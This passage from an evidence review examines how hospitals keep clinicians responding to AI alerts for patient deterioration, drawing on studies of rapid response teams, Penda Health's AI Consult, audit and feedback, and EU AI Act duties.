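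The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so some of the improvement came from changes in the patients. The automatic notification may explain only part of the rest, because the researchers also credit staff training and greater awareness.

More than six in ten high-risk stays still had no rapid response call, even though the notification was automatic. Some of these patients were probably receiving comfort care or had just been seen, and the team may have reviewed others without a formal call. The two percentages compare the periods before and after the launch, so they can't show whether the team's response increased further or declined over the following months.

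Ward staff can also make an alert work. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* followed four general medicine units at one academic hospital from January 2021 to November 2022. An EDI alert prompted nurses and doctors on these units to discuss the patient together. The study compared patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be similar apart from the alert (a regression discontinuity design). According to a summary by Edelson and colleagues, patients who crossed the threshold seemed less likely to need a rapid response call, intensive care or resuscitation.

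A direct comparison of the two approaches would be more useful. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four wards in New York, where alerts went either to the patient's own nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team. But the study grouped all these patients together and compared them with patients whose alerts nobody received, so it can't show whether the ward staff or the rapid response team responds better.

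With a dedicated team, the response to alerts depends less on whether ward staff still pay attention to them in the second or third year and more on the budget. The team at Inha worked only in the daytime on weekdays, so someone else had to answer alerts at night.

### Asking for reasons and retiring alerts

Some alerts require clinicians to give a reason before dismissing them. This makes it slightly harder to dismiss one without thinking and gives the hospital information about what is wrong with the alert, but it also takes time. At Duke, typing or selecting a reply took about five seconds longer than clicking, which would have added about 240 hours over the 175,357 alerts from its older early warning system.

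The reasons staff select when answering an alert are useful only if they choose them honestly. The San Diego nurses seem to have answered COMPOSER honestly throughout the five months. This is one of the few results on the reasons staff give over time, but every nurse had the same list of answers, so we can't tell from this result whether asking for a reason kept them responding.

The reasons clinicians give can also show that they ignored an alert they trusted. In another MedLog pilot, at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used data from wearable sensors to warn that a patient's tetanus was getting worse. Clinicians added comments to 1,105 of 3,406 records. As patients became sicker, clinicians more often judged that the alerts reflected the true severity of the disease, yet they ignored more alerts for the sickest patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that staff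 may have been tired of the alerts, unsure what they meant or already aware of the problem. If they already knew, a better model wouldn't have helped, but silencing the alerts for those patients might have.

The records also included dismissals worth reviewing. For one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the disease became severe. The pilot had only 15 patients, so it is better evidence for keeping such records than for any particular response rate.

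When staff hardly ever act on an alert, the hospital can retire it. This may make staff more likely to respond to the remaining alerts, since doctors at UCLA responded less to a useful alert when they had recently seen many others. The direct evidence is modest, since overrides fell only a little in the children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts. Kaiser took a milder step by removing its model's scores from ward dashboards, which changed who sees them but kept the model running.

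A low response rate alone doesn't justify retiring an alert. Nurses ignored most of Duke's older early warning alerts, but some of the alerts they did answer may have led them to patients who needed help. Before switching an alert off everywhere, a hospital could silence it on a few wards for several months, keep logging it, and check whether staff there take longer to reach patients who deteriorate.

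## Which organisational measures keep staff and AI working together?

Coaching by colleagues and feedback on each clinician's own responses to alerts have the best evidence, which comes mainly from a network of clinics in Nairobi. After the clinics repaired their software and began coaching, the share of visits that ended with a serious AI warning unresolved fell by about half. Hospitals usually introduce several such measures at once, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Other measures, such as naming an owner for each alert, seem sensible but are supported mostly by recommendations.

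### Active support at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses a large language model to check a clinician's notes for errors during the visit. The setting differs greatly from a hospital ward, since the patients were outpatients and saw clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

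An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice that clinicians could open or ignore. They had to acknowledge a red pop-up warning before continuing, but they didn't have to change their decision.

Penda changed the tool many times to make it usable for clinicians. The team first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them. So the team ran it each time the clinician finished a part of the record instead. In testing, closing a red warning started a new check of half-written notes, which could produce another red warning, so the engineers removed that trigger. The team also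 adjusted the criteria for a red warning to include missing vital signs but leave out most gaps in the patient's history, because filling them all would have changed too drastically how clinicians wrote their notes.

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software also checked the other half's notes but hid the results. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. Clinicians had to change something in the record to lower this rate, because dismissing a warning didn't affect it.

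For the first month, clinicians had training but no active support. The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, and the tool lowered it only slightly. Penda's staff then watched clinicians at work and found that slow systems were delaying the advice, a problem that testing had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. During the first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had produced several red warnings, and it is still unclear whether the clinician saw them. If Penda had only counted ignored warnings, it would have blamed staff for what may have been a software fault.

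Active support began on 1 March. Champions in each clinic, chosen for their good results, coached colleagues every week. Clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning during teaching sessions. Each clinician was told their left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers it put them in. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because a warning about a drug is of little use after the patient has collected it. By 18 April, the left-in-red rate was about 20% with the tool and still 40% without it.

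Clinicians also triggered fewer warnings. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% without it. At the start, roughly 37 of every 45 such visits also ended in red. At that ratio, the drop in first warnings would have lowered the left-in-red rate from 37% to 29%. It fell to 20%, so about half of the improvement came from clinicians resolving more of the warnings they received. (The split is approximate, because a visit can start green and turn red later.)

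Comparison with the group without the tool rules out a change in patients as the explanation. But the effects of the coaching and the software repairs can't be separated, because they came at about the same time and no group had the repaired tool without coaching. Active support had lasted only seven weeks when the study ended. It didn't persuade everyone, since the rate among the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end.

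Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool looked for errors in a sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the reduction in errors with the tool.

| Kind of error | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap in every row, so chance may account for some of the gain. The physicians also saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which could make the same care look better. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

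The left-in-red rate is also an imperfect target. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of treatment plans that ended on red, so about a third were acceptable. For investigations, the colour was unrelated to errors. One clinician complained of red warnings for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Pushing the rate towards zero would encourage clinicians to follow advice like that, so a hospital that copies the measure should also review a sample of unresolved warnings.

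### Tested measures and recommended ones

Researchers who study many systems keep finding that the same few measures help. In *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Bogner, Thomas and colleagues screened 10,875 records published up to May 2022 and found nine studies that reported what had helped or hindered a system in real use. Half of the helpful factors concerned how the hospital introduced the system, such as asking clinicians what they needed, involving them and forming a team from several professions. The evidence is thin, though, and the findings on forming a team and on planning both come from a single 2004 report on a rule-based system for high blood pressure.

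Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With the Usability and Adoption of Continuous Monitoring Devices*, surveyed 111 clinicians in 20 countries, three quarters of them nurses, about devices that monitor patients outside intensive care and send alerts. They also interviewed ten. They recommend short refresher courses, experienced "super-users" on each ward, regular reviews of the alerts and quick technical help. In their survey, however, clinicians who reported better organisational support didn't use the devices more often. The survey could have missed a benefit from support because the respondents were volunteers with experience of the devices, so few would come from wards that had stopped using them because of poor support.

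In the table, "compared" means that researchers measured responses or care with and without the measure, or before and after it. The frequencies either come from hospitals and clinics that have used them or follow from the measure itself.

| Measure | Who does it, and when | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed division of tasks | Nurses, doctors and the rapid response team, before launch | Recommended |
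| Training | Educators, before launch and for each new starter | Compared as part of a package |
| Local champions | A respected colleague in each clinic or ward, weekly | Compared as part of a package |
| Audit and feedback | The project team, weekly or monthly | Compared as part of a package |
| Reporting of bad alerts | Any user, at any time | Complaints before and after fixes |
| Bedside nurses' involvement | Ward nurses, before purchase and at each change | Recommended |
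| Protected time and staffing | Managers, on every shift | Compared as part of a package, in Kaiser Permanente's dedicated posts |
| Owner and committee | A named clinician, with meetings weekly at first and then monthly | Recommended |

### Who does what

An agreement on tasks should settle who looks at the patient first and how soon, who takes over if that person is busy, and what each may decide alone. The San Diego emergency departments settled part of this by agreeing on three answers nurses could give to a COMPOSER alert. Only one answer required a call to the doctor, so nurses had clear permission to close the other alerts themselves.

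Problems arise when staff have not agreed who responds to alerts at night or how doctors should record new alarm limits. At Inha, the rapid response team worked only in the daytime on weekdays. In Queensland, doctors announced new alarm limits without charting them, so nurses had to either break the protocol or call again. A hospital could address both problems by naming a night-time responder and treating a new limit as valid only after a doctor has charted it.

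In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, an essay on hospital management, Modi (2026) adds that staff need to know who has the final say and how the hospital will treat overrides. If disagreeing with the AI requires a longer note than agreeing, a tired nurse has a reason to agree. All this is plausible, but none of the studies cited here compared wards with and without an agreement on these points.

### Training and champions

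Penda's first month suggests that training before the launch isn't enough, though the software faults made that month a harsh test. Trained staff also leave, so every new starter needs training. A ward with new residents every month, like the one in Toronto, has to train doctors every month.

Nurses don't always get that much training. Half of the people Pan and colleagues interviewed complained of too little training, and one called it rushed. Another said that attendance rose when nurses could earn professional development points. In the survey, clinicians who had worked with the devices for longer used them more often. Practice may build confidence, but people who like a device are also more likely to keep using it.

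Unlike a course, a champion can help a colleague at the moment they get stuck. Five of the ten interviewees relied on experienced colleagues when something went wrong. But experienced staff can also set a poor example. One interviewee described senior staff who used the monitors only to take notes, and juniors followed their example. Penda avoided this by choosing champions who used the tool well. A ward that works in shifts would probably need several champions, and a replacement ready when one leaves. TREWS and Penda both had champions alongside many other measures, so the champions' own contribution is unknown.

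### Audit and feedback

The main argument for giving clinicians their own figures is that many at Penda were surprised by how they compared with their colleagues. Elsewhere, feedback has had mixed results. Treatment to prevent blood clots improved at three American community hospitals during a year of alerts, education and individual feedback, but slipped after the education and feedback stopped. Monthly feedback didn't prevent the decline on the medical ward in Zwolle, where nurses had doubted the system from early on. Feedback can show people that they respond less than their colleagues, but it may not persuade them that responding is worthwhile.

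Individual feedback also needs enough alerts per person. Penda's clinicians averaged about 217 study visits each during active support, so chance would typically shift a rate of 20% by only about three percentage points. An emergency nurse in San Diego received about five COMPOSER alerts in three months. With so few alerts, about 26% of nurses who would respond to 80% of alerts in the long run would appear to have a rate of 60% or less, and a ranking would mostly reflect luck. For rare alerts, a hospital could report figures for the whole unit, as the TREWS team did each week, or discuss single cases.

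Modi warns that tracking overrides can make staff feel watched and push them to follow the AI defensively. Feedback on patients whom an early response probably helped would carry less of that risk.

### Reporting bad alerts and involving bedside nurses

AI Consult had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so clinicians could report a bad warning with one click. They rated 12.5% of its 155,450 responses. In the first two weeks, about 13% of the ratings were negative. After Penda revised the model's instructions, the weekly share ranged from 4% to 7%. The revisions probably helped, although clinicians who disliked the tool may have stopped rating it.

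Reports like these are worth collecting because users notice faults that developers miss. Doctors in Bern, for instance, were the first to notice that BEACON gave useless alarms just after admission. Somebody then has to tell staff what has changed, including those who have stopped responding to alerts.

Nurses can also catch problems before a hospital buys or launches a tool. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise worries that companies and hospitals give nurses tools that nurses did not help design and that may not solve a problem they have. Goettl wants to involve informatics nurses, who can explain how an alert travels through the record, and triage nurses, who know what happens when it arrives in the middle of an assessment.

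The slow responses at Penda went unnoticed until someone watched clinicians at work, which supports Goettl's point. The San Diego team surveyed its nurses about their needs before launching COMPOSER. The best long-term example is older and doesn't involve AI. In the Midwestern clinics where doctors chose their own reminders, their response held steady for over six years, but they also received monthly feedback and, later, payments.

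### An owner and a committee

Reports and response figures are of little use unless someone has the authority to act on them by changing a threshold, silencing a faulty alert or asking for more staff. A committee of nurses, doctors and technical staff should also review the alerts regularly.

COMPOSER's team checked the model's sensitivity and PPV every two weeks and planned to retrain it if its performance fell below a set limit. As *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* points out, the study specified no such plan for a fall in compliance. A hospital could easily write one. When its control chart signals a drop, the owner would first check that alerts are reaching staff on time, then have clinicians review a sample of ignored alerts, and only then consider training. Penda's experience supports this order because coaching can't fix a warning that arrives late.

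### The extra work on short-staffed wards

All these measures take time from staff who may have none to spare. Modi argues that AI tools often add work instead of replacing it, because clinicians have to check the data behind a risk score, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even when the patient's condition is already obvious. Training, audits and committee meetings add to this work, and the time champions spend coaching colleagues is time away from patients.

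Penda's figures support the objection. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, which would add more than an hour over 20 visits. Most of the extra time seems to have gone into dealing with the tool's advice, and some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue. On a ward, following the protocol after an alert may take longer than dealing with the alert itself. Toronto's protocol called for six sets of vital signs in the day after an alert. If a patient would have had three sets anyway and each takes five minutes, 2.6 alerts a day would add 39 minutes of nursing work. That is manageable across a ward of 84 patients, but less so if one nurse has to do it all on a busy night.

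Modi argues that hospitals should treat introducing AI as a redesign of work. Before launch, managers would list the tasks around the alert and remove those of little value. Clinicians could override the AI without extra paperwork, and the hospital would put some of any savings into staffing and training. Modi suggests trying these changes on a small scale for three to six months and measuring workload and fatigue as well as accuracy.

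This is better than asking nurses to try harder, but the essay doesn't test it, and it works better for some tools than for others. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, all ten people said the devices made monitoring more efficient, and only two said alarms added to their workload. Those devices take measurements that a nurse would otherwise take by hand. A prediction model that uses existing records doesn't replace a task like that, so there may be little work to remove. The support is also expensive, and *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* questions whether hospitals outside academic centres could provide what COMPOSER had. A hospital that can neither remove tasks nor add staff would do better to send fewer alerts than to coach nurses to answer more than they have time for.

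### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk AI systems to take some of these measures. Most AI software that supports clinical decisions counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, because EU rules on medical devices require an outside body to assess it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of organisations that use such systems. A hospital must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the instructions for use, and inform affected workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. If the hospital has reason to believe the system poses a risk to health or safety, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cautions that an organisational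 chart doesn't prove oversight. A hospital would need to show who reviews the system, what that person may decide and how problems reach them.

These duties will apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They will apply to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both dates. A proposed reform of the device rules could still limit how far the Act applies to medical devices.

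Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require them to measure how often staff respond to alerts. A control chart with monthly points needs about two years of data, so a hospital that wants to detect a decline in the response rate should keep its logs for longer where privacy law allows.

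## What happens when the implementation period ends?

Compliance with an AI alert will probably fall when a hospital withdraws implementation support, but almost all the evidence comes from other hospital practices. With most of those practices, compliance fell after coaching, audits or feedback ended. It fell least where permanent staff took over this work.

### Three different endings

When a project ends, the researchers may stop measuring, the project team may stop supporting staff, or the hospital may switch the alert off. Each change has different consequences, even if all three happen in the same month.

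If the hospital stops only the measuring, staff may respond to alerts as well as before, but nobody will know. Clinicians are poor judges of their own compliance. *ERAS—Enhanced Recovery After Surgery* is a history of programmes that combine steps such as early eating and walking to help surgical patients go home sooner. It describes how the clinicians who wrote the first published protocol later reviewed their own patients' care and found that they were following only part of it. A ward manager without figures is unlikely to judge compliance with alerts any better.

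If support stops when the implementation period ends, the alerts continue, but nobody coaches the nurses, reports their response rates or follows up on technical faults. This matters most to a hospital that has bought a system to use for years.

Once a hospital turns the alert off, it can no longer measure compliance. It would instead need to know whether staff reach deteriorating patients as quickly as they did before the alert existed. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where results conflict on whether doctors lose skills after using AI.

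### Little direct evidence

Few researchers have studied what happens to hospital software after its first year or two. *Identifying barriers and facilitators to successful implementation of computerized clinical decision support* (Abell, Naicker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 44 publications about hospitals and sorted 357 reported barriers and facilitators using a framework for explaining why health technologies last or get abandoned. None of the 357 belonged under the framework's heading "Embedding and Adaptation Over Time". Ten of the studies took place before the software was in use.

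*A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) grouped 67 hospital papers by how long each system had been in use. Almost half of the 70 evaluations took place in the first six months, and only 15 took place after two years. The review excluded another 196 papers because they didn't report how long the system had been in use.

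The reasons clinicians gave for using or avoiding a system changed with its age. In the first six months, they complained that it slowed them down, that they couldn't see how it worked and that they had too little help with it. Between seven and twelve months, they reported better skills, but also delays in care, new kinds of error and doubts about the data behind the advice. After two to five years, they often weighed the advice against their own judgement and rejected it when the two conflicted. After more than five years, they reported workarounds, or unofficial ways of getting past a system's limitations. These can save time or cause mistakes, and a hospital that monitored its system only in the first year would miss them.

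These changes are less certain than they look because the review compared different systems of different ages and didn't follow the same clinicians over time. The systems studied after five years are also the ones that hospitals kept. Only 13 of the papers were about AI systems, and two more were about systems that were partly AI. Only one system identified as AI had been in use for more than two years when researchers studied it, and it gave advice on blood transfusions.

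The review also suggests that hospitals withdraw support early. Newton and colleagues found no mention of implementation work, such as collecting users' feedback, after the second year. No study looked at how new staff took up a system already in use. Hospitals may have continued this work without reporting it, but the longest records of responses to AI alerts, from Toronto and Kaiser Permanente, come from hospitals that were still supporting their staff.

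### Stopping audit and feedback

The remaining evidence on what happens when support ends is indirect, because none of the studies tested an AI alert. In the closest study, *Impact of daily auditing and weekly feedback on process of care* (Afessa, Bowron and colleagues, 2012), a conference abstract, compared sepsis care in 2009 and 2010 in a 24-bed intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. In 2009 the unit audited sepsis care daily and gave staff weekly feedback on seven steps of treatment. In 2010 it stopped both but kept its sepsis response team.

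| | Audit and feedback (2009) | Neither (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 378 | 399 |
| Lactate measured | 97.6% | 94.2% |
| Antibiotics | 91.0% | 85.7% |
| Fluids, to a target pressure | 74.3% | 59.6% |
| Inotropes (drugs that strengthen the heartbeat) | 58.2% | 36.6% |
| All seven steps | 50.8% | 29.8% |
| Died in hospital | 24.3% | 18.3% |

Compliance with all seven steps fell by 21 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Full compliance can't be higher than compliance with the least-followed step, inotropes, which fell by almost 22 points. Compliance with the simpler steps (lactate tests, blood cultures and antibiotics) fell by only three to five points each. If AI alerts follow the same pattern, staff should be more likely to keep taking a quick look at the patient after feedback ends than to keep following a long protocol.

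Deaths fell even though compliance did too, but the missed steps may still have mattered, because the two groups of patients may have differed in how ill they were. They did differ in the share of women, which was 39% in 2009 and 52% in 2010. A simple comparison of two years also can't rule out other causes of the fall in compliance.

A much shorter gap in feedback made no difference to doctors' recorded use of a calculator on a labour ward at the University of Pennsylvania. Hamm, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Daily weekday audit and feedback to clinicians for an inpatient intervention*, studied the calculator, which predicts a woman's chance of a caesarean when doctors induce labour. From Monday to Friday, a member of the study team told the doctor in charge which eligible women had no record of a discussion about their result. Nobody did this at weekends or on holidays. Over a year,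 doctors recorded using the calculator for 82.0% of the 651 women admitted on weekdays and 83.0% of the 171 admitted on the other days. This difference didn't change over the year.

This result supports less frequent feedback, but not ending it. The same doctors worked on weekdays and at weekends, and the next weekday's audit covered the women admitted since the last one, so a doctor who skipped the calculator on Saturday could still hear about it on Monday. Doctors who keep using the calculator during a two-day gap in audits may not keep using it for two years without them.

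### Practices that slipped

At a university hospital in Sousse, Tunisia, staff used a surgical safety checklist less after the project to introduce it ended. The checklist is a sheet of 19 checks that the team makes before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital*, reviewed 40 randomly chosen patient records a month. On average, 42.5% of the records contained a checklist during the 15 months of training and support, and 29.4% in the next four months.

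Monthly compliance peaked at 60% after eight months, but comparing 29.4% with that peak would exaggerate the decline. With only 40 records a month, the highest of 15 monthly rates would be expected to reach about 56% by chance, even if the true rate had been 42.5% throughout. The difference between the two averages, 42.5% and 29.4%, is 13 points, give or take about eight.

In interviews, nurses gave reasons why use might fall. The checklist was not part of hospital policy, and one operating room manager said, "Nobody checks if we do it or not." Nurses also found it hard to insist on the checklist when a surgeon was impatient. But most of these problems already existed during the project, and Aouicha and colleagues caution that the end of support may not have caused the decline. More emergency operations in the last four months could also have lowered the rate, since teams used the checklist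 in only 10% of emergencies.

Recovery programmes after surgery have run long enough to show how compliance changes over several years. According to Rodrigues Pessoa, Urkmez and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced recovery after surgery review and urology applications in 2020*, most studies found that compliance rose quickly and then fell in the following years. Three to five years later, the fall had made little difference to how long patients stayed in hospital, and complications had not increased. Staff may have dropped the steps that mattered least, or the steps may have become ordinary practice in a form that audits didn't count.

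The decline can be small. *Is It Possible to Maintain High Compliance* followed 400 consecutive patients who had bowel cancer surgery between 2012 and 2017. Median compliance was 76.9% for the first hundred patients, 92.3% for the second, and 84.6% for both the third and the fourth. Those percentages match 10, 12, 11 and 11 steps out of 13, so the median fell by one step after its peak.

Some long-term studies start with hospitals that did unusually well. *Identification of promising strategies to sustain improvements in hospital practice* describes Dutch research on recovery programmes three to six years after their introduction. From the 33 hospitals in the original project, the researchers chose ones that had achieved at least 70% compliance and short hospital stays. This excluded hospitals with a weak start, where support may matter most. It also makes some later decline likely, because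 unusually good first results are partly due to luck.

Support can also fade before anyone decides to end it. In *Implementation strategy fidelity evaluation for a multidisciplinary Chest Injury Protocol (ChIP)*, Kourouche, Curtis and colleagues (2021) studied a protocol for patients with injured ribs at two hospitals in regional Australia. It worked rather like an alert, in that emergency staff sent out a call and several teams were supposed to see the patient within an hour. The project team planned monthly audits for a year, but they became irregular after six months. The hospitals hired and trained eight champions, but only one stayed involved at each site.

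The study measured whether the support took place, not whether clinicians kept following the protocol, so it doesn't show that compliance fell. It does show that support planned for a year can last only half a year. The hospitals later added the audit to the job of a nurse who already reviewed unplanned transfers to intensive care, and the nurse continued it after the project team left.

### Gains that lasted

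A brain-injury rehabilitation unit in Melbourne kept most of its improvement in guideline compliance for at least three months after regular audits stopped. For *Using audit and feedback to increase clinician adherence to clinical practice guidelines*, Jolliffe, Morarty and colleagues (2019) audited two patients' care every fortnight for 14 months and discussed the results with staff. Median compliance rose from 38.8% to 83.6%. After three months without audits, compliance was 76.6% in months 18 and 19, still above the unit's target of 75%.

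The follow-up was too short to show whether the decline would continue. If compliance had kept falling by seven points every three months, the whole gain would have disappeared in about 16 more months. The samples were also small, with eight patients at the start, eight at the end of the audits and 20 at the follow-up. The unit was new, its staff were newly hired, and managers gave them paid time for the feedback sessions. Staff on an established ward might find it harder to change their habits and might return to them more easily.

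Individual practices differed in how well they lasted. At the start, none of the eight audited patients had a ward round that came to them, but all eight did at the end of the audits, and so did all 20 at the follow-up. By contrast, staff had agreed a role in the patient's care with the family for seven of the eight patients at the end of the audits but only 12 of the 20 at the follow-up. A possible reason is that a ward round has a fixed time and route, so nobody has to remember to do it differently, whereas somebody has to start a new conversation with each family. (With such small numbers, the second change could be due to chance.)

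The longest-lasting improvement on an ordinary ward was in Edinburgh, where Gallagher, Blackwell and colleagues worked on a 48-bed urology ward to speed up treatment for patients at risk of sepsis (*Successful prospective quality improvement programme for the identification and management of patients*, 2019). They taught nurses and junior doctors together, wrote a protocol for the ward and gave surgeons a form for instructions about infection after an operation. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 2.7% to 27.5%.

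The team then handed the audit to a permanent nurse practitioner on the ward and a new junior doctor, who recruited others to help with a simpler version. More than a year later, their figures showed that 90% of patients got antibiotics within an hour.

Some of the improvement from 27.5% to 90% may not be real. Gallagher and colleagues don't report how many patients the 90% is based on, and the simpler audit may have counted cases differently. The hospital had also lowered the warning score at which nurses had to call a doctor. But junior doctors on this ward change regularly, so the result can't depend on one group remembering their training.

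In Edinburgh, the support continued under someone who would still be there the next year, and it was small enough to fit into an ordinary job. The Australian chest-injury audit continued in the same way, while most of the champions on temporary contracts left. Rodrigues Pessoa and colleagues report similar lessons from Dutch hospitals that sustained their recovery programmes. These hospitals continued internal audits, gave staff short refresher sessions and reminders, and had several coordinators at different levels. They also changed how care was organised, as the Melbourne unit did with its ward rounds.

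This explanation is plausible, but no study tested it by comparing wards that handed over the work with wards that didn't. Teams whose improvements last also have more reason to publish. The Zurich ward described earlier is an exception, because treatment to prevent blood clots kept rising there after the teaching about the alert ended. Responding to that alert took one familiar order, so staff may have had little left to learn.

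### What the Korean trial can show

VITAL-MD, a trial of DeepCARS in four Korean university hospitals, won't show what happens when support stops. It collected data from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026, and the investigators expect the first results in 2027.

In what Kim and colleagues call a stepped-wedge design, the hospitals switched to the alerts in random order. Each hospital learned its date a month ahead and had a seven-day changeover. Before the switch, the software calculated scores but hid them from staff. The main analysis compares the rate of ward cardiac arrests with and without visible alerts, among patients whose score crossed the threshold. The investigators planned for about 7,000 such patients among nearly 73,000 admissions, enough to detect a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0%.

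Before and after the launch, the hospitals supported compliance mainly by teaching rapid response teams, ward nurses and doctors how to read the scores and respond to alerts. The main analysis groups all patients by whether their hospital had the alerts, regardless of whether staff responded. Separate analyses will look at compliance, changes in response time after the launch, and whether faster responses were associated with better outcomes.

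If response times in VITAL-MD lengthen, they will have done so despite continuing education. If they stay the same, that may still depend on the education. Testing this would have required some hospitals to stop the education while the alerts continued, preferably at different times, like the staggered stops that Wang and Baiocchi propose for the alerts themselves. No hospital in VITAL-MD did this during the trial.

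DeepCARS came without extra staff, unlike Kaiser Permanente's system, which used remote nurses. A hospital therefore loses less support when the investigators leave, so its response during the trial should be a better guide to routine use the following year. The four hospitals could check this easily by extracting the same response times from their records for the year after March 2026, if they have kept the alerts on.

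### Handing the alert over

To sustain an alert, a hospital has to make someone permanently responsible for tracking clinicians' responses, training staff, maintaining the model and managing the budget. The project team often does all four jobs, so they can all lapse at once when the team disbands.

The response data could go to someone who already reviews similar cases, like the Australian nurse who reviewed unplanned transfers to intensive care. A clinician could review 20 randomly chosen alerts a month in just over three hours, at ten minutes each. The sample would be too small to detect a modest decline within a month, but it would show why staff were not acting on alerts. The new reviewer should take over while the project team is still there to explain how it counted a response, because a change in the definition can look like a change in behaviour.

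Someone who is present when new staff arrive needs to be responsible for training. In Melbourne, every new starter had a session on the guidelines during their ward induction. In Edinburgh, a surgical trainee taught sepsis care at the junior doctors' induction. These sessions are easier to sustain than a separate course because the hospital has to run inductions anyway. The ward's educator could use the induction to explain who responds to the alert, how quickly, and what to do if the patient looks well.

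The model needs a technical owner to watch for drift and a clinical owner to decide on the threshold. Both need to know about changes to other software. Newton and colleagues cite two decision-support systems that stopped fitting into clinicians' work after hospitals changed related record systems, one about a year after its launch and the other after more than five years. Newton's thesis, *Identifying clinicians' needs for the acceptance and use*, similarly found that routine use could break down when a system stayed the same while the work around it changed. A simple safeguard is to require a test of the alert before any major change to the patient record system.

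The budget has to cover the people who respond as well as the software. The Australian hospitals planned to pay their champions from research money for only three months, and the Melbourne programme also depended on outside funding. Kim and colleagues assessed six hospitals for VITAL-MD but excluded two that had closed their rapid response systems for lack of money. If a hospital did this after an AI alert went live, the software could keep sending alerts to a team that no longer existed.

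A hospital can withdraw its support in stages. It could first move a few wards from weekly to monthly feedback while continuing to count responses on every ward. If response rates on those few wards held up for several months, it could move the other wards to monthly feedback too. If the rates fell, it could restore weekly feedback while the people who knew how to run it were still employed.
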